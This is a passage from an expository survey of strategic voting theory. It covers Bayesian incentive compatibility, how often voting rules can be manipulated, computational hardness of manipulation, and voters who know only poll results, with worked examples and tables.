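A rule must meet the condition for every utility function that fits a voter's ranking, but only for the beliefs that voters actually hold. In the two Borda elections, the Borda count fails even if p is only 0.01, because a voter with u(b) below 0.01 should lie. D'Aspremont and Peleg prove that a rule that meets the condition for all possible beliefs is strategy-proof. If lying helps a voter in even one profile, that voter will lie when certain of that profile.

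For some committees and beliefs, no suitable rule exists, even if lotteries are allowed. Suppose three members have the rankings abc, cab and bca, each is nearly certain of the others' rankings, and an alternative must win whenever two members put it first. If all three are honest, at least one alternative has a chance of one third or more. Suppose it is c, which the first member ranks last. If she reports bac, two members put b first and b wins for certain. She gains if she likes b nearly as much as a. If a or b is the alternative with a chance of at least one third, another member is in the same position.

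### When every ranking is equally likely

Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, asked which rules satisfy the condition for given beliefs. They assumed that beliefs are independent, so a voter can infer nothing about another voter's ranking from her own or from anyone else's. If she also considers every ranking equally likely, many ordinary rules satisfy the condition.

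It is enough for a rule to be neutral, meaning that it treats all alternatives alike, and to satisfy elementary monotonicity, meaning that a winning alternative still wins if one voter moves it up one place. As Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen (2015) note in *Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, the Borda count, plurality and all other rules that award points by rank have both properties, provided the tie-break is also neutral. An alphabetical tie-break is not neutral. Under plurality with two voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, a voter who ranks the alternatives c, a, b has reason to lie if she likes a enough, even if she thinks the other voter is equally likely to favour each alternative.

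Suppose instead that three voters use plurality and that voter 1's first choice wins any three-way tie. Voter 2 ranks a, b, c and is considering a vote for b. Each cell shows the winner if she votes for a, then the winner if she votes for b.

| | Voter 3 votes for a | Voter 3 votes for b | Voter 3 votes for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 votes for a | a, a | a, b | a, a |
| Voter 1 votes for b | a, b | b, b | b, b |
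| Voter 1 votes for c | a, c | c, b | c, c |

The lie helps her in one case, when voter 1 votes for c and voter 3 votes for b. If all nine cases are equally likely, a, b and c win with probabilities 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9 when she votes honestly, and 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9 when she lies. The lie only swaps the chances of a and b, so with these probabilities it cannot help anyone who prefers a to b.

The same thing happens under any neutral rule when all rankings are equally likely. An alternative's chance of winning then depends only on where the voter ranks it, and a lie only changes which alternative gets which chance. Honesty is therefore best if a higher place never gives an alternative a smaller chance than a lower one.

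Elementary monotonicity guarantees this. Suppose her second choice, b, wins with some set of ballots from the others, and a and b are then swapped on all of those ballots. By neutrality, a would win if she also swapped them on her own ballot. If she then moves a back to first place, a still wins. Each profile of the others that elects b can therefore be paired with its own profile that elects a, so a is at least as likely to win as b.

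### Almost every other independent belief

But Majumdar and Sen also found that, for almost all independent beliefs, a rule for three or more alternatives that satisfies the condition must be dictatorial if it elects any alternative that everyone ranks first.

When voter 1 votes for c in the plurality example, voter 2's lie makes c less likely to win if voter 3 votes for b and more likely if voter 3 votes for a. A voter 2 who ranks a, b, c and is nearly indifferent between a and b will therefore lie unless voter 3 is at least as likely to favour a as b. For a voter 2 who ranks b, a, c, the condition is reversed. If beliefs are independent, both versions of voter 2 have the same beliefs about voter 3, so both can be truthful only if a and b are equally likely to be voter 3's favourite. The same argument applies to every other pair, so voter 2 must believe that each alternative is voter 3's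 favourite with probability one third.

Mishra (2014), in *A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms*, turns this idea into a general proof. He compares two types whose rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring alternatives, x and y. As in the plurality example, the comparison shows that switching from one ranking to the other cannot change the probability that any other alternative wins.

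A prior is generic if no two different sets of profiles for the other voters have the same total probability. With a generic prior, equal probabilities mean that the same profiles elect each of these other alternatives before and after the exchange, so exchanging x and y on one ballot can never affect whether a third alternative wins. The Borda count violates this condition in Election 1, where voter 1 elects a by exchanging b and c. The plurality example also violates it, because exchanging a and b can stop c from winning.

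If a rule meets this requirement and also satisfies elementary monotonicity, nobody can gain by swapping two neighbouring alternatives in their ranking. Results by Gabriel Carroll and Shin Sato imply that nobody can gain by a bigger lie either, so the rule is strategy-proof. Mishra shows that when voters may have any ranking of three or more alternatives, elementary monotonicity follows if the rule elects a unanimous favourite. The rule is then dictatorial, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

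"Almost all" here means that if we drew the probabilities at random, the chance of getting a non-generic prior would be zero. But people don't form beliefs that way. Mishra notes that under a generic prior no two voters can have the same probability distribution. A voter who thinks of the others as strangers from one population, and has no reason to expect different rankings from different people, therefore has a non-generic prior. Most anonymous rules still don't keep voters honest for all beliefs of this kind. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) shows that an anonymous rule that does, and that comes close to respecting unanimous preferences, must be close to random dictatorship.

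The theorem also does not distinguish a small failure from a large one. Suppose voter 2, who ranks a, b, c, thinks each of the others favours a with probability 0.33, b with probability 0.34 and c with probability 0.33. Plurality now fails the test. But with utilities of 1 for a and 0 for c, she gains by voting for b only if her utility for b is above 0.99, and then by at most 0.0033.

### Restricted preferences and lotteries

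The median rule for single-peaked preferences is strategy-proof, so it works whatever voters believe. Mishra proves that, with single-peaked preferences, every ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible rule is strategy-proof if the prior is independent and generic and the rule satisfies elementary monotonicity. Under these conditions, knowing voters' beliefs doesn't give a designer any more rules to choose from. The published version, *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in restricted domains*, also covers several other kinds of restricted preferences, including single-dipped ones, where voters have a worst point and like alternatives more the further they lie from it.

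Without elementary monotonicity, some very strange rules pass. In one of Mishra's examples, three voters choose between a and b. If they all agree, their favourite wins, and otherwise the alternative with fewer votes wins. Let the probabilities that voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer a be 0.49, 0.47 and 0.43. If voter 1 prefers a and says so, a wins whenever the other two agree with each other, which has probability

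$$0.47\times0.43+0.53\times0.57=0.5042.$$

If a voter who prefers a votes for b, a wins when the other two voters disagree, which has probability 0.4958. She does slightly better on average by voting honestly, and so do the other two. The rule therefore satisfies ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility, but it elects the less popular alternative whenever the three voters disagree.

*Symmetric reduced form voting* (2022) finds that, with two alternatives and independent beliefs, any rule that passes has a strategy-proof counterpart. For each report a voter can make, the counterpart gives that voter the same probability of each outcome as the original rule does. But the counterpart may not respect unanimity, even if the original rule does.

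More rules satisfy ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility (OBIC) if they can choose the winner by lottery. *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules* shows that with two voters and a generic independent prior, some anonymous rules other than random dictatorship satisfy OBIC and never elect a Pareto-dominated alternative. *Some further results on random OBIC rules* identifies priors, some of them generic, for which an OBIC rule can give compromise candidates a positive chance of winning. Random dictatorship, by contrast, never elects a candidate who is everyone's second choice. For rules limited to a finite set of lotteries, however, the same article finds a condition on priors under which only random dictatorship satisfies OBIC.

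### Voters who expect others to agree with them

Majumdar and Sen's negative result relies on independence, because it compares voters with different rankings who hold the same beliefs. But people often expect others to share their views. Bhargava and colleagues give the example of a chess journalist who ranks Carlsen first, Kramnik second and Aronian third in a vote for player of the year. She thinks the other voters are more likely to be unanimous in ranking Carlsen first than in ranking Kramnik or Aronian first, and more likely to all have Carlsen and Kramnik as their top two than to all have any other pair.

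In the plurality example, suppose each voter thinks that each of the others shares her favourite with probability 0.4 and favours each of the other alternatives with probability 0.3. If voter 2 ranks a, b, c and votes honestly, a wins with probability 0.64 and c with probability 0.18. If she votes for b, a's probability of winning falls to 0.28 and c's rises to 0.21. A voter who ranks b first holds the same beliefs with a and b swapped, and she also does better by voting honestly. Since honesty is now strictly better, it remains the best choice even if the probabilities are slightly wrong.

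Bhargava and colleagues prove that any neutral rule that satisfies elementary monotonicity and respects unanimity passes for some positively correlated beliefs, and for all beliefs close enough to them. The correlated beliefs can be arbitrarily close to the uniform prior, so even a slight expectation of agreement can be enough if it has the right form.

They also found a more general condition, which requires honesty to compensate for every successful lie. Suppose a voter ranks a first, b second and c third, and in some case lying gets her a instead of c. There must then be another case in which honesty gives her at least as large an advantage, whatever her exact utilities. One case in which honesty gets her a instead of b is not enough, because a voter who likes b almost as much as a would lose almost nothing by lying there. Any rule that meets this condition and respects unanimity passes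 for some positively correlated beliefs.

*Correction to "Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs"* (Bose and Roy, 2022) gives a counterexample to Bhargava and colleagues' claim that every rule that passes in this way must meet the condition. In the counterexample, lying gives the voter *a* instead of *c* in one case, a gain of 1. Honesty gives the voter *a* instead of *b* in a second case, which is worth 1−*v*, and *b* instead of *c* in a third, which is worth *v*. Together, the two benefits of honesty offset the gain from lying, although neither does so alone. The positive result still holds, and slightly more rules qualify than the original theorem allowed.

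### Rules that use strength of preference

A group could also ask its members how strongly they feel. Suppose three people each give two alternatives a utility between 0 and 1, and the alternative with the higher total wins.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Person 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.5 |

If everyone is honest, b wins. If person 1 reports 1 for a and 0 for b, a wins by 1.7 to 1.0. The others have the same reason to exaggerate, and once all three do so, they are taking a majority vote, which a wins by two to one although b has the higher total utility.

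Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, prove that an ex ante Pareto efficient rule is Bayesian incentive compatible only if it is dictatorial. A rule is ex ante Pareto efficient if no other rule would give someone a higher expected utility, before people learn their preferences, without giving someone else a lower one. The theorem holds for any number of people and alternatives and any correlation between people's utilities, as long as every combination of utilities is possible and their distribution is continuous.

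The proof first shows that an efficient rule must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. If the rule is not dictatorial, at least two people have positive weight, so one of them has no more than half the total. That person never loses by raising her report for her best alternative to 1 and lowering her report for her worst to 0. Since the others' totals for the alternatives could be close, this exaggeration sometimes changes the outcome in her favour, so she gains on average. By the revelation principle, the result also covers every other procedure for reaching an efficient decision.

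This does not contradict the positive results for correlated beliefs, because the rules in those results use only rankings and are not efficient in this demanding sense. Honesty and full efficiency together require a dictator, but honesty alone does not. For example, Kikuchi and Koriyama's earlier article, *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (2022), gives a non-dictatorial rule for two alternatives that is Bayesian incentive compatible and uses only which alternative each participant prefers.

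Rules can still use some information about intensity. Tilman Börgers and Peter Postl studied two people with the opposite rankings abc and cba. Suppose each person's utility is 1 for their favourite and 0 for their worst, and their utilities for b are v and w respectively. An efficient rule that weights them equally would elect b whenever v + w is above 1. But if v = 0.4 and w = 0.9, the first person prefers a fair coin toss between a and c to b, so she might report a utility of 0 for b to prevent it from winning.

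Suppose instead that b wins only if both say they prefer it to the coin toss, and that they toss the coin otherwise. Nobody has a reason to lie, and when v and w are both 0.9, each gets 0.9 instead of the 0.5 that the coin toss would give. But with utilities of 0.4 and 0.9, they toss the coin, for a total expected utility of 1.0 instead of the 1.3 that b would give them. The outcome can depend on whether each person's utility for b is above one half, but not on its exact value.

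The economist Semin Kim shows more generally that, when the alternatives and the voters are symmetric in advance, some incentive compatible rule that uses the intensity of preferences does better than every rule that uses only rankings.

A group that makes many similar decisions can come closer to efficiency. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein's linking mechanism limits how often each person may report each strength of preference, so a person who exaggerates on one issue must understate her preferences on another. She gives up influence over other decisions instead of paying money. But to set the limits, the designer must know how often people really feel strongly.

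### What a designer would have to know

d'Aspremont and Peleg's main positive result shows how a rule can depend on beliefs. In one application, a committee consists of a chair with a veto and two other members, who can block the chair only if both oppose her. The chair's favourite wins unless it is a particular alternative, say a, and both members prefer her second choice to a. In that case her second choice wins with some probability. The designer has to set these probabilities so that she cannot gain by naming a false second choice.

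Suppose the chair thinks that both members prefer b to a with probability 0.5, and c to a with probability 0.25. Suppose also that b wins half the time when she names it and both members prefer it to a, while c always wins in the same case. She then loses a with probability 0.25 whether she names b or c, and has no reason to lie. But if the designer has misjudged her beliefs, and she thinks both members prefer b to a with probability only 0.4, she loses a with probability 0.2 by naming b. If her utilities are 1 for a, 0 for b and between 0 and 0.2 for c, she should name b even though she prefers c.

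Bhargava and colleagues require that a rule keep working after small errors like this one, citing the economist Robert Wilson's argument for such robustness. When beliefs are independent, Majumdar and Sen's theorem implies that dictatorship is the only rule respecting unanimity that meets this requirement. Many more rules meet it when beliefs are positively correlated, but Bhargava and colleagues start with a rule and choose beliefs to suit it. A designer has to find a rule that suits the beliefs voters already hold, a problem they say they cannot solve in general. For one rule, they show that no common prior makes honesty strictly better for everyone, although separate priors that do so can be arbitrarily close to one another.

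In many elections, some voters know that most people disagree with them. Suppose that voter 2 in the plurality example, who ranks a, b, c, thinks that each of the others favours a with probability 0.1 and b or c with probability 0.45 each. If she votes honestly, a, b and c win with probabilities 0.19, 0.405 and 0.405. If she votes for b, these become 0.055, 0.6975 and 0.2475. With utilities of 1 for a and 0 for c, she should vote for b if her utility for b is above about 0.46. The positive results for correlated beliefs do not cover her, because they require her to think that the others are more likely to be unanimous for a than for b. A supporter of a could not believe that after seeing a reliable poll with a far behind.

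## 1985–2015: how often a chance to manipulate arises

Whether a voter should lie depends on what she believes about the others, but we don't need to know anyone's beliefs to count the profiles in which a lie would work. The Nitzan–Kelly index, named after the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jerry Kelly, is the share of all profiles in which at least one voter can gain by lying. The index is one in nine in the earlier plurality example with two voters and three alternatives.

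The index counts a profile once, whether one voter or every voter could gain there, and doesn't measure the size of the gain. It also gives every profile the same weight, however implausible.

### Comparing rules by their profiles

The Borda count has a reputation for being especially easy to manipulate. Kelly (1993) tested this in *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't* by counting the profiles in which some voter could gain by manipulating. With two voters, three alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking, the Borda count was manipulable in 14 of 36 profiles. Kelly then generated 50,000 other rules by picking a winner at random for each profile, excluding dictatorships and rules with fewer than three possible winners. On average, voters could manipulate these rules in 30.9 of the 36 profiles, and only one of the 50,000 did as well as the Borda count. The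 gap was wider with three voters, who could manipulate the Borda count in 51 of 216 profiles and the least manipulable random rule in 184.

This comparison is too favorable to the Borda count, because most random rules are absurd. Many reject an alternative that both voters rank first. Kelly therefore repeated the experiment with rules that meet some minimal standard.

| Rules for two voters and three alternatives | Average number of manipulable profiles (out of 36) |
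|---|---|
| Any rule | 30.9 |
| Anonymous rules | 30.6 |
| Pareto optimal rules | 16.5 |
| Rules under which a winner still wins if voters move it up | 13.4 |

Requiring a rule to treat voters alike has almost no effect on how often it can be manipulated, but requiring Pareto optimality makes manipulation possible much less often. This is partly because the two voters share a favourite in 12 of the 36 profiles. A Pareto optimal rule must elect that favourite, so neither voter can gain by lying. In the last group, the Borda count can be manipulated in 14 profiles, slightly more than average, although Kelly sampled only 1,000 rules from that group and could not show that his method drew them evenly.

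A low index doesn't make a rule good. Suppose voter 1 is a dictator, except that b wins when she reports abc and voter 2 reports bca. Voter 1 can gain in that profile by reporting acb. When voter 1 reports abc, voter 2 can gain by reporting bca if his true ranking is bac or cba. Nobody can gain in the other 33 profiles, so this rule has a lower index than plurality, but almost nobody would want to use it. Kelly gives a similar rule for three voters. It almost always elects the same voter's favourite, and voters can manipulate it in only 5 of 216 profiles.

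### Lone voters and coalitions

These elections are tiny, and a lone voter has much less influence in a large one. Suppose voter 1 ranks c, b, a in a plurality election that only a or b can win. Voting for b instead of c helps her only if the other voters leave a and b tied, because a would win the alphabetical tie-break without her vote for b. If each of the others tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b, the chance of a tie is about 8 per cent with 100 other voters, 0.8 per cent with 10,000 and 0.08 per cent with a million.

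A voter's chance to manipulate falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, show that when all rankings are equally likely, the alternatives' scores grow in proportion to n but typically differ by only about √n. A tie is then one of roughly √n plausible margins. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* accordingly notes that, under plurality, any given voter can manipulate in at most a share of profiles proportional to 1/√n.

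The chance falls much faster if the electorate leans even slightly to one side. If 10,000 other voters each vote for a with probability 0.52 and for b with probability 0.48, the probability of an exact tie is less than three in a million.

A group of voters can overcome a larger margin. Pritchard and Slinko, in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, calculated how many voters it takes to close the gap between the top two alternatives under rules that award points by rank, again assuming that all rankings are equally likely. If a first place is worth one point and a last place none, the average number is about

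$$\frac{E\,\sigma}{d}\,\sqrt{n}.$$

Here Eσ√n is the average margin between the top two alternatives. E depends only on the number of alternatives and is 1.036 for three, and σ is the standard deviation of the points on one ballot. We divide the margin by d, the most that one voter can reduce it by lying. In large elections under plurality or the Borda count, the quotient is also approximately the average size of the smallest coalition that can manipulate the result.

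With three alternatives, σ is 0.471 for plurality and d is 1, because a supporter of the third alternative can give the runner-up one more vote. For the Borda count, σ is 0.408 but d is only one half. Someone who prefers the runner-up to the winner can raise the runner-up from second to first or lower the winner from second to last, but she cannot do both, because only one of them can be second in her sincere ranking. A coalition therefore needs about 49 members under plurality and 85 under the Borda count with 10,000 voters, and about 490 and 850 with a million. By this measure the Borda count is harder to manipulate than plurality, although its Nitzan–Kelly index was higher in the election with two voters. Pritchard and Slinko prove that, for three or four alternatives in a large electorate, closing the gap takes more voters on average under the Borda count than under any other points rule.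 But closing the gap is not always enough, because the third alternative may overtake both leaders. With three alternatives, rules close to antiplurality can therefore require a much larger coalition than the formula gives.

There are almost always enough suitable voters to form the coalition. If each of 10,000 voters is equally likely to hold any of six rankings, about 1,667 hold each one, far more than the coalition needs. As the electorate grows, the probability that some coalition can manipulate the result therefore approaches 1 for every points rule except antiplurality, which elects the alternative with the fewest last places. With three alternatives, the probability for antiplurality approaches one half.

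Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer found the same threshold for a very large class of rules and under broader assumptions about the votes. As Conitzer and Walsh report, the manipulators' chance of being able to change the result goes to zero if their number grows more slowly than √n, and to one if it grows faster. In an electorate of a million, √n is 1,000, or one voter in a thousand.

This threshold, too, depends on the election being close. Suppose 45 per cent of 10,000 voters favour a, 35 per cent b and 20 per cent c. Under plurality, 85 voters cannot overturn a's lead of 1,000 votes. If the 2,000 supporters of c all prefer b to a, just over half of them can elect b by switching. With these vote shares, the number of voters who must switch grows in proportion to the electorate.

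### Could manipulation be too hard to compute?

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that computational difficulty might also protect against manipulation, because a voter cannot use a profitable lie that would take too long to find. They considered a voter who knows all the other ballots and wants to know whether any ballot she could cast would elect a particular alternative.

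For many rules, including plurality and the Borda count, they found a quick method. The voter puts the alternative she wants to elect in first place. She then fills each remaining place with any alternative that would not overtake her choice from there, and gives up if there is none. In Election 1, the other ballots gave a, b and c 4, 6 and 2 points. Putting a first raises it to 6. Putting b second would give b 7, so she puts c there, which gives c 3. She puts b last, which leaves it tied with a at 6, and the tie-break elects a.

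For some other rules, the problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large class of difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that the problem is NP-hard for instant runoff. It is also NP-hard for the Borda count if two voters have to coordinate their ballots.

However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It implies that every method will be slow on some elections, but these might be unusual ones that never occur. It also concerns what happens as the number of alternatives grows. With three alternatives there are only six possible rankings, and with five there are 120, so a voter who knows the other ballots can try them all.

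Even with many alternatives, there are good methods for finding a manipulation in typical elections. Ten alternatives can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, but Conitzer and Walsh describe a method for instant runoff that doesn't need to try them all. For a given number of voters, its running time grows only as 1.62 to the power of the number of alternatives, a factor of about 125 for ten alternatives. In Walsh's experiments, the method often found manipulations quickly with hundreds of alternatives. For coalitions under the Borda count, a simple method that builds the members' ballots one after another needs at most one more member than the smallest coalition that could succeed. Conitzer and Walsh warn that the hardness results may "lull us into a false sense of security".

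These methods might depend on peculiarities of particular rules. Theorists needed a result about all rules to show that no other reasonable rule is hard to manipulate in most elections.

### How often a random lie succeeds

Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan published the first such result in 2008, and the full version with Nathan Keller followed in 2011. Suppose we draw a profile at random, with all rankings equally likely, and replace voter i's ranking with another random one. Let $M_i$ be the probability that this makes voter i better off by her original ranking. Let ε be the smallest share of profiles whose winner we would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship or a rule with at most two possible winners. For three alternatives, they proved that

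$$M_1+M_2+\dots+M_n \ge C\,\varepsilon^6,$$

where C is a positive constant that is the same for all rules and all numbers of voters. If we also pick the liar at random, the probability of success is at least Cε⁶/n.

For plurality with two voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, ε is 1/9, because c wins in only four of the 36 profiles, and changing the outcome in those four gives a rule under which c never wins. Each voter can gain in two of the 36 profiles, by voting for a, and a random ranking puts a first one time in three. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are therefore both 1/54, so a randomly chosen voter who reports a random ranking gains about 2 per cent of the time.

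This theorem covers only three alternatives, which can be ranked in just six ways, so it could not settle whether manipulation is hard to compute. In *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009), Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel extended it to four or more alternatives for neutral rules, which treat all alternatives alike. They represented each profile as a point, joined two points if they differ in one voter's ballot, and divided the points into regions by winner. A voter can change the winner only at a border between regions. If a path starts on the border between a and b and ends on the border between c and d, it must pass a place where nearby profiles have at least three different winners. The original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then guarantees that a voter can gain by lying at some nearby profile. The rest of the proof shows that there are many such places.

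Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the condition of neutrality, which few practical rules meet exactly because of how they break ties. They define ε as the distance to the nearest strategy-proof rule. With n voters and m alternatives, the share of profiles in which some voter can gain by lying is then at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\,n^{67}\,m^{166}}.$$

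The corresponding bound for neutral rules is ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰), with ε measured from the nearest dictatorship.

Both bounds are inverse polynomial, so they shrink only as a fixed power of n and m. This rules out an exponential decline, which would soon make manipulation negligible. The results also show that in all the profiles that the bound guarantees, some voter can gain from a simple lie, rearranging at most four neighbouring alternatives in her ranking. With 20 alternatives, she has at most 391 such lies to try, out of more than two quintillion false rankings.

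However, the bounds are useless as estimates. Even with ε set to 1, which is higher than any real rule could reach, the bound for neutral rules with 1,000 voters and four alternatives is about 10⁻³¹, and the general bound is about 10⁻³⁴⁰. For plurality with two voters and three alternatives, the general bound is below 10⁻¹³⁸, although the true share is one in nine. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them. Any bound of this kind must shrink as the number of voters grows, because under plurality a single voter can change the result only when the leaders are within about one vote of each other.

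The theorems therefore show that no reasonable rule is almost perfectly safe, but they don't show that a lone voter often has a chance to manipulate. Friedgut and his co-authors add that even if a random voter often succeeded, a small minority might have many profitable lies while most voters could find none.

### Elections built from real opinions

All these theorems assume that every ranking is equally likely and that voters' rankings are independent. Some assumption about voters' preferences is unavoidable because, as *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* points out, for any rule we could imagine an electorate whose preferences always fall in profiles that nobody can manipulate. But this one implies that all candidates in a large plurality election get almost the same share of the vote, which is not what happens in real elections.

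Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, used real people's opinions instead. They took 610 surveys, conducted between 1977 and 2008, from the Politbarometer, a German survey series that asks people to rate politicians on a numerical scale. For every possible set of three politicians in each survey, they treated the respondents who had rated all three as voters. This gave them 126,637 elections, typically with up to about a thousand voters each. They built another 847 from American surveys in presidential election years and generated further elections from four mathematical models.

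They tested 54 rules on these elections. A rule failed in an election if the voters who preferred some candidate to the honest winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots together. They also checked how often honest voting elected the candidate with the highest total rating. These are some of the results for the German surveys:

| Rule | Elections a coalition could manipulate | Honest voting elects the highest-rated candidate |
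|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0% | 51.8% |
| Instant runoff | 2.0% | 94.5% |
| Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise instant runoff | 2.0% | 95.2% |
| Plurality | 22.5% | 90.3% |
| Approval voting | 28.1% | 95.4% |
| Borda count | 37.7% | 95.4% |
| Highest total rating | 81.9% | 100% |

Instant runoff does well because a coalition has few ways to manipulate it. Suppose a wins and the coalition wants b. If most voters prefer a to b, b cannot beat a in the final round, so the coalition must get a eliminated first. Nobody in the coalition ranked a first, so it cannot reduce a's first choices, and it can succeed only if a has no more than a third of them. If most voters prefer b to a, those voters can elect b by ranking b first, but this situation arises only when b was eliminated in the first round.

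The second and third rows of the table illustrate a general result. Suppose a rule lets any majority that knows the other ballots elect whomever it likes. Changing the rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one then never creates a new opportunity for a coalition to manipulate. To see why, suppose no coalition can overturn a's victory under the original rule. Then no majority prefers another candidate b to a, because it could have elected b. So no other candidate is the Condorcet winner, and a also wins under the new rule. The voters who prefer b to a already rank b above a, so lying cannot give b the majority over a that a Condorcet winner needs. They couldn't elect b under the original rule either, so they can't elect b under the new one. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie prove in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?* that the change removes some opportunities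 for most common rules that don't already elect the Condorcet winner. Instant runoff with three candidates is an exception, which is why its figure stays at 2.0 per cent.

Across the 54 rules, the scores for resistance to manipulation from the American surveys had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the German surveys. The correlation between the German scores and those from the model with equally likely rankings was only 0.57. In that model, coalitions could manipulate many of the rules in nearly every election, in line with Pritchard and Slinko's theorem. In the German surveys, they could manipulate plurality in fewer than one election in four. For coalitions, the usual assumption that all rankings are equally likely greatly exaggerates how often manipulation is possible and distorts the comparison between rules.

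The surveys are better evidence than a model, since respondents had no obvious reason to misstate their opinions. But the politicians they rated were not necessarily running against each other, and every election had only three candidates. Green-Armytage and colleagues did not test manipulation by lone voters, because one voter rarely decides a large election. Durand and colleagues cite both theory and analyses of real elections to support the same point.

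The figures also include every election in which a suitable coalition exists, even if its members would never have found one another and the other side could have responded. According to Durand and colleagues, for example, left-wing voters in the 2002 French presidential election discovered only afterwards that they could probably have defeated the main right-wing candidate by uniting behind the main left-wing candidate.

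## 2008–2025: voters who know only a poll result

The counts of manipulable profiles are based on the assumption that manipulators have seen all the other ballots. Most voters have seen a poll at best, and many could not estimate the probabilities of the profiles consistent with it. Since about 2008, researchers have studied which insincere ballots such voters can cast without risking a worse outcome, and how this depends on what the pollster publishes.

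### A test without probabilities

*Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) represents a voter's knowledge as a set of profiles of the other voters' ballots. She knows the true profile is in this set, but not which one it is. A lie is a dominating manipulation if it is at least as good for her as honesty in every profile in the set, and better in at least one. If the set contains only the true profile, this is manipulation in the classical sense.

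In the two Borda elections, voter 1 has no lie that dominates honesty if she knows only that b leads. Burying b gives her a worse result than honesty in Election 2. Her other four lies all lower a's score, and none lowers b's score by more, so they can never lift a past b. But if the pollster publishes the scores of Election 1, she knows that burying b elects a.

A dominating lie never lowers a voter's expected utility, whatever her utilities and whatever probabilities she gives to the profiles in her set. It raises her expected utility if she gives a nonzero probability to a profile in which it works. But a voter may have good reason to tell a lie that is not dominating. For example, burying b raises voter 1's expected utility if she thinks Election 1 is likely enough. A rule that allows no dominating lie is therefore safe only from very cautious voters, and even they have a reason to lie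 under a rule that allows one.

### With no information at all

Conitzer and colleagues prove that a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no dominating lie under the Borda count, or under any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The argument for the second kind of rule is simple when the number of other voters is even. Any lie ranks some candidate y above a candidate x whom the voter prefers. She may face an electorate in which half of the others rank x first and y second, and the other half rank y first and x second. Her ballot then decides which of the two is the Condorcet winner, so the lie elects y instead of x.

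For points rules in general, their theorem requires at least 6(m−2) other voters, which is 12 when there are four alternatives. The result fails without some such condition. Under antiplurality, the alternative with the fewest last places wins. Suppose two voters use this rule to choose among a, b, c and d, with ties broken alphabetically. They can put at most two alternatives last, so d never wins, and a voter who honestly ranks d last wastes her ballot. The table shows the winner for a voter whose true ranking is b, c, a, d.

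| The other voter ranks last | She honestly ranks d last | She ranks a last |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | b |
| b | a | c |
| c | a | b |
| d | a | b |

If she ranks a last, she does at least as well in every row and better in three, so she should lie even though she knows nothing about the other ballot.

A voter might also know parts of the other rankings, for example that a colleague prefers x to y but not where he places z. A voter who knows the complete rankings can quickly find out whether she has a profitable lie under the Borda count. Conitzer and colleagues prove that the corresponding problem for partial rankings is NP-hard, even if each ballot has at most four pairs whose order she doesn't know. They find the same for most of the other rules they study, but not for plurality and antiplurality. They conclude that limiting voters' information is a promising way to prevent strategic voting.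 But this is another worst-case result about elections with many alternatives. With three alternatives, a ranking contains only three pairs, so a voter in a small committee can check every possibility.

### When the poll names the winner

Conitzer and colleagues also remark that most rules are immune to manipulation if the voter knows only the current winner, meaning the alternative that would win if only the other ballots were counted. Later authors reach the opposite conclusion for many of the same rules because they assume a different poll.

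Suppose she ranks a, b, c, the rule is plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking, and the other ballots alone would elect c. Alternative a may be just one vote behind c, in which case her vote for a elects it. She would lose this chance by voting for b, so voting for b does not dominate honesty. Now suppose that she answered the poll honestly and c still came out ahead. Then a loses even with her vote, so she gives up nothing by voting for b, and if b is one vote behind c, her vote elects b.

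The framework in Gori's *Manipulation of social choice functions under incomplete information* (2021) covers both kinds of poll. For each ranking a voter might hold, an information function lists the sets of profiles to which she might narrow down the other ballots. A rule is manipulable under this information if some voter with some ranking has a dominating lie for one of the sets on her list. The voter has full knowledge if each set contains a single profile, and no knowledge if the only set contains every profile. Because the sets may depend on her own ranking, the framework can also describe a poll that includes her answer.

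Annemieke Reijngoud and Ulle Endriss studied such polls in 2012, and in 2016 Endriss and further co-authors extended the analysis to other forms of partial information. According to Berzi and colleagues, Reijngoud and Endriss proved that knowing the winner is enough to manipulate points rules that give more points for a first place than for a second and break ties by a fixed order. Berzi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rules that may return several winners.

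Their result relies on one simple lie. Suppose z wins and a voter prefers both x and y to z, with x directly above y in her ranking. If she swaps x and y, y may gain points, x may lose some, and every other score stays the same. Either z still wins or y does, and she prefers y to z. With three alternatives, a voter is in this situation when she ranks the announced winner last, so no lie can give her a worse result. Voter 1, however, ranks b second and could end up with c if she lies.

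### Why less information can mean more lies

Publishing less about a poll's result discourages voter 1 in Election 1 from lying, but it encourages other voters to lie.
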